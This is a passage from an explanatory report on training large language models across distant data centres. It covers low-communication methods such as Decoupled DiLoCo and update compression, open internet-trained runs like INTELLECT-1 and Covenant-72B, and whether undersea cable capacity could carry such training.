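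When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits only until a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, have reported. It fetches the fragment from those learners, combines their versions, applies the outer update and sends the result to all learners. A learner that is offline doesn't count in that round. Faster learners will have processed more data since the last exchange, so the synchroniser gives them more weight.

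The team set the quorum at one in most experiments, which would be a poor choice by itself. In a test with eight learners on two generations of Google's chips, the slowest learner ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation. When the synchroniser waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. A quorum of one raised this to 100%, but the model's average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the synchroniser usually used the work of just one learner. Adding a grace window lets the synchroniser wait a little longer for other learners once the quorum is met, as long as the result will still arrive in time. With this window, the chips stayed fully busy and the score recovered to 37.0.

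This matters for a developer that has older chips in one country and newer ones in another, or that wants to borrow idle chips abroad. The team simulated a daily cycle in which extra learners joined a run for part of the time. When the extra computing was 25% of the base, Decoupled DiLoCo took 90% of the normal time, while data parallelism took 107% because adding sites slowed the run more than the extra computing sped it up. With 300% extra, Decoupled DiLoCo took 62% of the normal time and data parallelism took 80%.

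### Sending fewer bits

The simplest form of compression is quantisation, which rounds each number so that it takes fewer bits. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 different values, but a 4-bit number can have only 16. If the permitted values are multiples of 0.08, Ohio's difference of 0.30 is sent as 0.32.

Rounding errors can build up over many rounds. Error feedback limits this by storing each error at the site and adding it to the next update. Ohio sent 0.02 too much, so if its next difference is 0.21, it subtracts 0.02 and rounds the resulting 0.19 to 0.16. Its total over the two rounds is then 0.48, compared with a true total of 0.51. Without error feedback, it would have rounded 0.21 to 0.24, for a total of 0.56. The benefit grows with time because error feedback keeps the accumulated error within half the gap between neighbouring permitted values.

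DiLoCo tolerates coarse rounding well. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a model with 2 billion parameters and found that going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss, the measure of prediction error, by only 0.09%. Going down to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and 1 bit by 83%. Average image scores also fell at 4 bits, from 36.6 to 34.4. Most of that drop came from one benchmark whose scores also varied widely between the team's other runs, so it may be noise. Epoch AI mentions experiments with 1-bit updates using other methods, but nobody has yet shown that they work at scale.

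Sparsification leaves out most entries. A site may send only the largest ones, or a random selection, and use error feedback to keep the rest for later. Epoch AI estimates that going from 8 bits to 4 and sending a quarter of the entries would allow a model eight times as large over the same connection. This estimate doesn't count the data needed to identify which entries were sent. A simple map of them takes 1 bit per parameter, as much as the values themselves (a quarter of 4 bits). The total is then 2 bits per parameter, a fourfold saving over 8 bits. A random selection avoids the map, because both sites can generate the same selection from a shared starting number, but it doesn't favour the entries that matter most.

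Compression can also make pipeline parallelism practical over slow links. *Agora* describes a method that confines the activations passing between stages to a small set of directions, so that a much shorter list of numbers describes them, which cuts traffic about a hundredfold. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on a 200 Mbps connection, it would cut the sending time for each microbatch from 1,200 milliseconds to 12, short enough for the data to be sent while computation continues. However, the model has to work with restricted activations from the start. In a run with 8.6 billion parameters over internet connections, *Agora* reports 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster, a figure that also includes losses from unreliable volunteer machines.

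When training uses many sites, limiting which sites exchange data with each other also helps reduce the bandwidth needed. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* proposes exchanging data within small groups of sites that change from round to round, while equipment in the network copies outgoing data and adds up incoming data on the way. The paper was written by staff of the foundation behind the network it models, and its evidence is a simulation. The approach doesn't help a run with two sites, because each site has only one partner.

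### Google DeepMind's results

Google DeepMind announced Decoupled DiLoCo on 23 April 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives three headline comparisons with data parallelism and reports that the first two come from simulations.

| | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth for eight data centres | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | Simulation |
| Useful work under frequent failures | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
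| Average benchmark accuracy | 64.4% | 64.1% | Trained models |

The bandwidth figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters and 1-second steps, with chips spending 95% of their time computing. According to the appendix of the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's paper, the 0.84 Gbps figure also requires 4-bit updates; with 16-bit updates, the method needs 3.3 Gbps. With two data centres instead of eight, data parallelism needs 113 Gbps and Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needs 0.49 Gbps. These figures are lower because each site in a ring of eight has to send 1.75 times as much data as a site in a pair.

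The 0.84 Gbps figure seems to assume less frequent exchanges than the experiments that measured model quality, in which each fragment crossed once every 24 steps. At 4 bits per parameter the model comes to 20 gigabits, and the ring raises this to 35. At one second per step, sending 35 gigabits every 24 steps takes about 1.5 Gbps, even with the link in constant use. The simulated figures fit an interval of around 100 steps much better. At 24 steps the saving would be at most about 140-fold, which is still very large but less than the 236-fold the headline figures imply.

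The failure comparison needs a similar adjustment. The simulation assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails every 26 seconds. The 27% figure is for data parallelism that stops completely whenever a chip fails. Modern systems can continue with fewer chips, which raised data parallelism's result to 58%. That is the fairer figure to compare with the newer method's 88%. At 150,000 chips the gap narrows, with 98% for the newer method and 88% for data parallelism. The gain comes from dividing the chips into eight independent groups, so a developer could get much of it within a single campus.

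Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model over real distances, using eight learners in four US regions connected at 2 to 5 Gbps. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. In the paper, the team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because they gave the conventional method, data parallelism, only the minimum bandwidth, while a company planning a large run would arrange more in advance. The model's gradient is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 seconds to cross a 5 Gbps link once, so data parallelism was bound to be slow. The comparison with a single data centre is more informative. The run across four regions was about as fast as the same method in one data centre, and each exchange finished within a single computing step.

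### The two examples recomputed

The formula for bandwidth stays the same, but the sites now have a whole round to send the data instead of one step. For the trillion-parameter model, with 4-bit updates and rounds of 100 local steps at 10 seconds each, the sites exchange 4 terabits every 1,000 seconds, or 4 Gbps. For Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, they exchange 288 terabits every 480 seconds, or 0.6 Tbps.

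| Method, between two sites | 1 trillion parameters, 10 s steps | 72 trillion parameters, 4.8 s steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange every step, 16 bits | 1.6 Tbps | 240 Tbps |
| Every 100 steps, 16 bits | 16 Gbps | 2.4 Tbps |
| Every 24 steps, 4 bits | 17 Gbps | 2.5 Tbps |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 4 Gbps | 0.6 Tbps |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits, chips wait for up to 5% of the computing time | 80 Gbps | 12 Tbps |

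Every row except the last assumes that data transfer takes up all the available time, which Streaming DiLoCo nearly allows. The last row is for plain DiLoCo, in which chips stop computing while data is exchanged.

The smaller model's 4 Gbps would fit within the 10 Gbps business connection that was far too slow for data parallelism. The larger model's 0.6 Tbps is 0.3% of the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA and 10,000 times less than the 6 Pbps in Epoch AI's design. Sending data throughout the step, which data parallelism can't fully do, reduces the bandwidth needed by a factor of 25. Exchanging only every 100 steps reduces it by another factor of 100, and going from 16 bits to 4 reduces it by a further factor of 4.

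A developer would still want a bigger link than this. When a site joins a run or returns after a long failure, it needs a current copy of the weights and of the running averages that its software keeps for each parameter. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team puts this at three times the size of the model, or 48 terabits for a trillion parameters at 16 bits each. Sending that much data at 4 Gbps takes over three hours. The team's software requires a returning site to catch up within one round, which in this example would need 48 Gbps on top of the normal traffic.

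### The price in model quality

The best evidence on quality comes from Charles and colleagues, who trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, tuning the settings separately for data parallelism and DiLoCo. They varied the number of replicas (copies of the model that train separately between exchanges), with an exchange every 30 steps. The table shows the difference in loss between DiLoCo and data parallelism for the same amount of training data; lower is better.

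| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

More replicas make the model worse, but the penalty shrinks as the model grows. With two replicas, the 2.4-billion-parameter model was slightly better than with data parallelism. Charles and colleagues predicted that this advantage would continue in larger models, and their runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters matched the prediction. The single-replica results help explain how a method that communicates less can produce a better model. A single replica has no others to exchange updates with, so its improvement comes entirely from the momentum in the outer update. With two replicas, this benefit can outweigh the harm from training apart.

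A percentage increase in loss is hard to interpret, so Epoch AI expresses it as an equivalent cut in training computation. On its reading of the study, going from 1 to 8 nodes reduces quality as much as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. The figures for the largest model suggest a somewhat smaller penalty. With data parallelism, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times the computation and lowered the loss by 0.134. Training the larger model with eight DiLoCo replicas instead raised the loss by 0.025, which is equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of about 1.3. The two estimates are compatible because Epoch AI's baseline is one DiLoCo replica, which does better than data parallelism.

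Epoch AI then extends its estimate to 10,000 nodes by assuming that every eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, and arrives at about six times the computing for the same quality. It calls this a naive calculation, and no experiment in the study came near that number of nodes. Experiments with smaller models do show the penalty growing:

- *LACCO* (2026) trained a model with 134 million parameters, and DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.941 with 2 replicas to 3.143 with 16, or about 7%. Three variants that overlap the exchange with computing did slightly or much worse with 16 replicas, at 3.154 to 3.445.
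- *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) went up to 128 replicas with a 178-million-parameter model. A new way of combining the updates gave a loss 5.8% lower than DiLoCo's at that number, but every low-communication method it tested still lost ground to data parallelism as replicas were added.

Part of the cause is that the replicas split a fixed batch. With 2 replicas, each computes its gradients from half the batch, but with 1,000, each has only a thousandth, so its gradients are much noisier. Data parallelism averages this noise away before it changes any parameters, whereas in DiLoCo each replica updates its parameters using its own noisy gradients many times before the next average. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) proves for a simplified version of DiLoCo that several replicas produce more noise than one with the same total batch. *How Inner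 Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces much of the damage to the software that chooses the size of each local update, because it has to estimate running averages of the gradients from too little data.

The replicas also drift in different directions. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that their outer gradients are nearly at right angles to each other, which makes the average shorter than the individual gradients. If *M* replicas each have an outer gradient of length *R*, the average has a length of about *R* ÷ √*M*. That is 71% of *R* for 2 replicas, 35% for 8 and 1% for 10,000. A developer can restore the length by averaging the lengths and directions separately, as the team did for most of the model, but this doesn't bring the replicas' directions closer together. With 16 replicas, this method raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

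A few large sites therefore incur a much smaller penalty than thousands of small ones, but the penalty is still a strong reason to avoid DiLoCo where fibre is cheap. By Epoch AI's rule, using each of the 23 sites in its 10-gigawatt design as a replica would reduce effective computing by a factor of about 1.8. No company would give up nearly half the value of its data centres and chips to save part of a fibre network that costs far less than 1% as much. DiLoCo is more attractive for undersea links, where bandwidth is scarce, and the developer doesn't need 23 replicas to use it. Since each replica can use ordinary data parallelism internally, the sites on each continent could synchronise at every step over land and form a single replica. Only two replicas would then exchange updates by sea, and Charles and colleagues found almost no penalty with two.

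### How far the evidence reaches

Charles and colleagues compared models with up to 10 billion parameters, and the Decoupled DiLoCo Team compared benchmark scores for models with up to 9 billion. The 12-billion-parameter run tested speed. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet with related methods, is larger but still has only 72 billion parameters. The recomputed examples apply the methods to models 100 to 7,000 times as large as those in the controlled comparisons.

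The trends with model size and amount of training data are both encouraging. Charles and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than frontier developers use. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners. On text, it scored slightly lower than a model trained with data parallelism after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1) and slightly higher after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5).

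The gap in the evidence on mixture-of-experts models matters more, because the bandwidth savings would be largest for them. The two that the team trained had only 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. These models need to spread tokens evenly across their experts, but in Decoupled DiLoCo each learner can balance only its own tokens. The results were still close to those of data parallelism, which the team found potentially surprising. The experiments don't show whether that holds with hundreds of experts per layer and trillions of parameters.

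The tests of 4-bit updates were also small. The 0.09% increase in loss was measured on a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens. Epoch AI expects that developers can combine many of these techniques at frontier scale, but also expects some to fail, since many remain untested at scale or in combination. A company that tried them on a frontier run would risk months of computing time on its most expensive machines based on an extrapolation. It would probably want to run progressively larger trials first.

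### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use distant sites without DiLoCo's changes to how gradients are combined. In the asynchronous form that Epoch AI describes, the training site sends out copies of the weights, and the other sites send back transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks. The training site compares the scores of attempts at the same task and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Meanwhile, the other sites keep generating transcripts with the copy they have, which is often two to five steps out of date.

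The bandwidth is different in each direction:

*outward = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time between copies*

*return = tokens generated per second × bits per token*.

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, a reinforcement-learning step takes five minutes, and each copy of the weights takes two steps to send. The generating site then receives a new copy every ten minutes, as in the earlier example, and works with weights that are two to four steps old. This requires 27 Gbps at 16 bits per weight, or 13 Gbps at 8. If steps took one minute and the weights still had to be at most four steps old, a new copy would have to arrive every two minutes, and the 16-bit figure would rise to 133 Gbps.

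The transcripts need much less bandwidth. A site that generates 10 million tokens per second, using 64 bits in total for each token and the probability the model gave it, sends back 0.64 Gbps. This rate grows with the number of chips generating text, but not with the size of the model. Tasks that involve images or large files would increase it.

At 27 Gbps, this example needs more bandwidth than the 4 Gbps for DiLoCo, because the weights cross more often and at higher precision. But it moves a large part of the work to the generating site, since generating text takes more chip time than computing the gradients from it. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect with a 32-billion-parameter model, the generating machines used four times as much computing as the training machines. Because of the delay, the training site also has to process each transcript again with the current weights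 before training on it. Each additional generating site needs its own copy of the weights, so two sites in Europe would double the traffic across the Atlantic unless one passed its copy to the other over land.

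## Has anyone trained a model across borders or oceans?

In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a language model called INTELLECT-1 on machines in North America, Europe and Asia. The machines exchanged their updates over the internet. The model had 10 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. No developer has publicly documented a frontier run that crossed a national border or an ocean. Several developers have confirmed spreading a run across more than one data centre, but they seldom disclose how far apart the sites were.

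### What the large developers have disclosed

Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes SuperPods, which are groups of 4,096 of the company's own AI chips. Google connected these groups within and across data centres and used data parallelism between them. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that the training run used several sites with several clusters at each. Transformer notes that it remains unclear how many sites there were or how far apart. Google DeepMind gave locations for its later test in four US regions, but the model in that test had only 12 billion parameters.

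Meta has trained models across several buildings since Llama 4, but the buildings were close together. Meta reports that nearly all the traffic between them arrived within 85 microseconds, and light covers only about 17 km of fibre in that time. Li and colleagues treat training across distant regions as a future step.

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. A 2025 paper on power supply, co-written by OpenAI staff, mentions large jobs that run across several data centres on the same electricity grid. Sites on one grid can be hundreds of kilometres apart, but not across an ocean.

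Microsoft makes the broadest claim. At its Build conference in 2025, executive Scott Guthrie said the company could combine AI data centres around the world through its AI wide-area network (AI WAN). He said the network had up to 400 terabits of bandwidth and enabled training across several regions of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. These statements describe the network's capabilities but don't identify a model trained across continents. The bandwidth figure is also a total for the whole network, so it doesn't show how much data any two sites can exchange.

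In November 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI WAN connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same job. The sites are about 1,000 km apart, and the route between them stays on US soil. Transformer reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. He inferred that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across several of them. Spending that much is good evidence of a plan to train across sites, but it doesn't show which training runs have used the fibre.

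Anthropic, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have disclosed a frontier run across distant sites. The test on 64 Huawei chips at three sites, described earlier, was far too small to count as one. NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn probably used the longest documented link for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Frontier developers publish little about their infrastructure, so their silence is only weak evidence that no run has spanned a longer distance.

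### INTELLECT-1: a ring around the world

The model INTELLECT-1 was trained on machines in five countries, contributed by 30 companies and individuals (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Training ran for 42 days on up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each machine trained alone for 100 local steps, or about 38 minutes. Then all of them synchronised using DiLoCo, sending 8 bits per parameter around a ring that ran from the United States to Europe, then Asia, and back.

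| Location of the machines | Median time to synchronise | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% |

The exchange took more than three times as long once it crossed the Atlantic, but the signal's travel time accounted for very little of the increase. In a ring of 14 machines, each machine passes data to its neighbour 26 times per exchange. Even if the signal took a tenth of a second each time, travel would add less than 3 seconds.

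Low bandwidth explains the rest. Each machine in such a ring sends nearly two copies of the 80-gigabit update, or about 150 gigabits, which takes only 0.3 Gbps over 469 seconds. The links could carry at most 0.5 to 4 Gbps, and some of them slowed suddenly for no apparent reason. Software therefore measured the links throughout the run and reordered the ring to avoid the slowest ones. Jaghouar and colleagues found that the private-network software connecting the machines was also a bottleneck, particularly between continents. With dedicated links of 100 Gbps, each machine could send its 150 gigabits in 1.5 seconds.

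Adding machines also delayed training. Each new machine had to download the current state of the model before joining, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Prime Intellect paused the whole run during these downloads because the loss rose briefly when it let the other machines continue. The delays were manageable because machines joined only every few days.

### INTELLECT-2: generating attempts on scattered machines

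Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, using the asynchronous form of reinforcement learning described earlier (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). One trusted cluster trained the model, while contributors' machines elsewhere generated attempts at mathematics and programming tasks.

The training cluster sent out 62 gigabytes of weights at each step, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 Mbps. Each step took 21 to 22 minutes, and the transfer ran alongside the other work, so it caused almost no idle time. The run shows that ordinary connections are good enough for this form of reinforcement learning with a model of that size.

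The gains in quality were small. The model's score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect went back to centralised training for the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

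### Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B

The largest of the open runs, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens and kept only the biggest entries in each update. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a scoring program selected which updates to include and rewarded the participants who sent them. The paper describes the participants as globally distributed but counts them by blockchain IDs, which do not reveal location, so Covenant-72B is less certain evidence of an ocean crossing than INTELLECT-1.

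In each round, the machines trained for 20 minutes and then synchronised for about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. They sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries in each update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That is 0.22 bits per parameter, or about 16 gigabits for the whole model, 146 times less than sending every entry at 32 bits. Each participant uploaded its updates to storage at the company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded them from there, so the participants did not connect to each other directly.

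Lidin and colleagues give the link speeds as at most 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads, which is too slow to match the 70 seconds. With 20 participants, each has to download 19 updates, or about 300 gigabits, which would take 10 minutes at 500 Mbps. The figures roughly agree if the limits were really 500 and 110 megabytes per second, or 4 and 0.9 Gbps. If so, the run needed good business internet connections and is not evidence that home broadband would be enough.

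More recently, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, the company Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. It split the layers among machines connected over the internet, using the compressed form of pipeline parallelism described earlier. *Agora* reports that outsiders contributed 330 machines over the 40 days, about 60 of them at any one time. Pluralis ran another 44 itself, including all those that held the first and last layers.

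Contributors needed a download speed of at least 200 Mbps and a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds. In that time a signal can travel through 8,000 km of fibre and back, which is enough for a direct Atlantic crossing but not for a Pacific crossing of 10,000 km. The median delay was 28 milliseconds, which puts at least half of the machines within 2,800 km of Pluralis's measuring point by fibre, so much of the pool may have been on one continent.

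### How good are the models?

Lidin and colleagues tested several models in the same way. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, where guessing scores about 25%. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a short text.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 |
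| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, although it trained on little more than half as many tokens. This is encouraging for the method, but Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and frontier models have improved greatly since then. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the models trained on different text and Covenant-72B finished its training on selected data that included instructions, code and mathematics. Consilience, from the company Nous Research, did no better than guessing on the MMLU benchmark, so training on a trillion tokens over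 the internet does not guarantee a useful model.

Nobody trained INTELLECT-1 in one place for comparison, so it is harder to tell how much quality it lost by training across continents. A commenter in the online discussion *INTELLECT-1 release* makes this point and cites an earlier Prime Intellect experiment with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in which four machines that synchronised every 125 steps needed 20% more computing to match a single cluster. Epoch AI's comparison is more favourable. It estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about as well on Epoch's general capabilities index as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that took a similar amount of computing.

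Pluralis trained a reference model in one cluster, on the same data. The reference model ran for 27,000 of the full run's 60,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower over those steps. The small gap suggests that unreliable machines and links did little damage. Because both models used the same compression, the comparison doesn't measure how compression affected the loss.

### The gap to the frontier

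Researchers express the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes. A common approximation is

*FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens*.

This gives 6 × 10²² for INTELLECT-1 and 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B. Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10²² for its own run.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If that trend had continued, someone would have trained a model over the internet with about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B stayed within Epoch AI's range, and Pluralis-8B was smaller. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, and no much larger internet run has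 gone unnoticed, the gap is now closer to 5,000-fold.

The open networks also have little computing power. Epoch AI put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about a 300th of what Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could deliver. Lidin and colleagues' published batch sizes and timings imply a much lower average of about 7 × 10¹⁶, less than a 4,000th of Fairwater's capacity.

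Epoch AI expects a shortage of chips to hold these projects back more than bandwidth. A network as large as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could manage about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, would be enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody has assembled nearly that much for training. More volunteers would help only if the run can use them. Pluralis capped the number of contributors at about 60 and never admitted two-thirds of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join.

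### What are the large overseas campuses for?

A company with its own chips and fibre would face fewer of these difficulties, and several are building large campuses abroad. They mostly describe these campuses as places to serve users and local customers. When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, in May 2025, it stressed how many people live within 2,000 miles, which matters for inference but not for training. Two months later it announced Stargate Norway and promised priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, with spare capacity for users elsewhere in northern Europe. Google presented its planned hub in Visakhapatnam, India, as a way to meet demand for digital services.

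Some data centres in South-East Asia also host separate training runs. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models there to get access to Nvidia chips. This is the rental arrangement described earlier. Guthrie's remark about combining data centres around the world is the closest any of these companies has come to describing a joint run between continents.

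A campus's owner can later use it for something other than its stated purpose, since the same chips can often both train models and serve users. INTELLECT-2 also shows that a site can contribute to training while doing only inference. A developer could have a campus in Norway or Abu Dhabi generate attempts for reinforcement learning at night, when fewer local users need it, and send the results to a training site in the United States. The training run would then cross an ocean, but the owner could still accurately call the campus an inference site.

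## How much can undersea cables carry, and who controls that capacity?

A training run that linked a campus in Norway or Abu Dhabi to a site in the United States would share undersea cables with video calls, bank transfers and all other data sent through them. The training runs in the examples so far need anywhere from 4 Gbps to 6 Pbps, a range of more than a million to one, while the capacities of most new cables differ by no more than a factor of about three.

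### Fibre pairs and electrical power

A cable's capacity is its number of fibre pairs times the capacity of each pair. MAREA, which runs 6,600 km from Virginia Beach to northern Spain, has eight pairs. The Fast Mode's *Telia Carrier, Telxius Ink Multi-Terabit Network Capacity Deal* gives the cable's original design capacity as 160 Tbps, or 20 Tbps per pair, and reports that newer technology raised the total to 200 Tbps. Telxius, one of the cable's partners, also gives 200 Tbps on its page *Marea*. For upgrades like this, the operator only replaces transmission equipment on shore, so the seabed isn't disturbed.

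Such gains are running out. Shannon's law sets the maximum rate at which any channel can carry data without errors:

*capacity = range of frequencies × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)*.

Each amplifier along the route adds noise, so a long cable tends to carry less data per fibre pair than a short one. Stronger light increases capacity only a little. If the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, each hertz of the frequency range carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits per second, and doubling the light's power raises this to about 5. Splitting the original power between two fibres gives each about 3.1 bits per second, or 6.2 in total. A cable with limited power therefore carries more data with more fibres and weaker light in each.

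The power is limited because it has to come from shore. The repeaters sit one after another along a single electrical conductor, and each needs an amplifier for every fibre. If the repeaters are 80 km apart, a cable as long as MAREA would have about 82 of them, with about 1,300 amplifiers in total for eight fibre pairs or about 3,900 for 24. Powering them all takes either a higher voltage, which strains the insulation, or a thicker conductor, which makes the cable heavier and more expensive. In *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026*, Miller (2025) of TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks the world's cables, puts the current limit at roughly 24 pairs for this reason.

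Meta's *Introducing the Candle Subsea Cable* (2025) describes a system at that limit, an 8,000 km cable between Japan and Singapore with 24 fibre pairs and a capacity of 570 Tbps, which should open in 2028. Each pair will carry about 24 Tbps, slightly less than on MAREA, so Candle's higher total comes entirely from having more pairs. According to Meta's announcement of another cable project (2025), other new systems typically have 8 to 16 pairs, which would carry 190 to 380 Tbps at Candle's rate per pair. Short cables can carry more. S&P Global (2026) reports that Artemis, a 280 km cable between Crete and the Greek mainland, will have at least 24 pairs carrying up to 30 Tbps each and could reach 1 Pbps, which would take about 34 pairs.

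On land, an operator can power amplifiers from the local electricity grid. Miller notes that conduits on land can support thousands of fibre pairs, and extra fibre costs little once the trench is open. In Epoch AI's design, doubling the number of fibre pairs from 120 to 240 would raise the cost per kilometre by about 11%.

Epoch AI assumes that each fibre pair carries 51 Tbps, in 64 channels of 800 Gbps. That is about twice the rate per pair of the long undersea cables, and well above even that of Artemis. The assumption matters little on land, because if each pair carried only 30 Tbps, the developer could make up the difference by adding 80 pairs, which would cost about $4,500 per kilometre.

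### How much whole routes carry

Cable owners announce potential capacity, which assumes the best available equipment on every fibre pair. Lit capacity is the part that operators have equipped and switched on. Operators light more as customers need it, which can take several months (Burdette, 2025, *What's the Difference Between Lit Capacity and Potential Capacity?*). Utilisation on major routes has only recently passed 50%, according to Brodsky (2026) in *Building Tomorrow's Internet*. But international demand doubles every two to three years, so a half-lit cable can fill up within a few years.

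The North Atlantic has the most capacity of any ocean route. *Submarine Cable Connectivity in the Atlantic* (Burdette, 2024) lists 15 systems there, including one due in 2026. Six date from 1998 to 2003 and the other nine from 2015 or later. If those nine average as much as MAREA, they could carry 1.8 Pbps, and the older ones might bring the route to about 2 Pbps. This is a rough estimate, because some of the nine are smaller than MAREA and the newest are larger. At 50% utilisation, operators would have lit about 1 Pbps of that total. Even if all nine newer systems matched Candle, they would carry 5.1 Pbps, less than the 6 Pbps in Epoch AI's design.

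From 2018 to 2022, the Atlantic had about twice as much lit capacity as the Pacific and three times as much as the routes between the United States and Latin America, according to Burdette. If that ratio still holds, the Pacific has about 0.5 Pbps lit today. The gap is probably narrowing, since Brodsky expects more than $3 billion of new trans-Pacific cables between 2026 and 2029.

Europe to East Asia is a smaller route, and prices suggest that capacity there is scarce. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) reports that lease prices between Marseille and Singapore fell only 2% per year from 2021 to 2024, compared with an average of 11% across the main global routes.

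The Gulf has cables in every direction, but Mauldin (2025) found in *The Global Submarine Cable Network* that 84% of the Middle East's international capacity in use connects to Europe. A training run split between Abu Dhabi and Virginia would therefore probably need capacity on two routes, one from the Gulf to Europe and another across the Atlantic.

### Which training runs would fit?

The table compares the bandwidth needs calculated earlier with the capacity of a 25 Tbps fibre pair, the MAREA and Candle cables, and the whole North Atlantic, roughly estimated at 2 Pbps. All figures are per direction.

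| Need | Training run | One fibre pair | MAREA (200 Tbps) | Candle (570 Tbps) | North Atlantic (about 2 Pbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gbps | 1 trillion parameters, 4-bit exchange every 100 steps | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.0007% | 0.0002% |
| 1.6 Tbps | 1 trillion, exchange every step, sending all the time | 6% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 32 Tbps | 1 trillion, exchange every step, chips wait for up to 5% of the step | 1.3 pairs | 16% | 6% | 1.6% |
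| 240 Tbps | 72 trillion, exchange every step, sending all the time | 10 pairs | 1.2 cables | 42% | 12% |
| 6 Pbps | 72 trillion, Epoch AI's design | 240 pairs | 30 cables | 11 cables | 3 times the route |

Every run of the trillion-parameter model fits on a single cable. Ordinary data parallelism would need about 16 Tbps in practice, rather than the ideal 1.6 Tbps, but would still fit on one fiber pair.

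Without low-communication training, the 72-trillion-parameter model would need 240 Tbps, a large part of a new cable's capacity. That is about a quarter of all unlit North Atlantic capacity, which is split among many owners. Low-communication training can cut the requirement to 0.6 Tbps, or about 2% of a fiber pair, which would fit easily.

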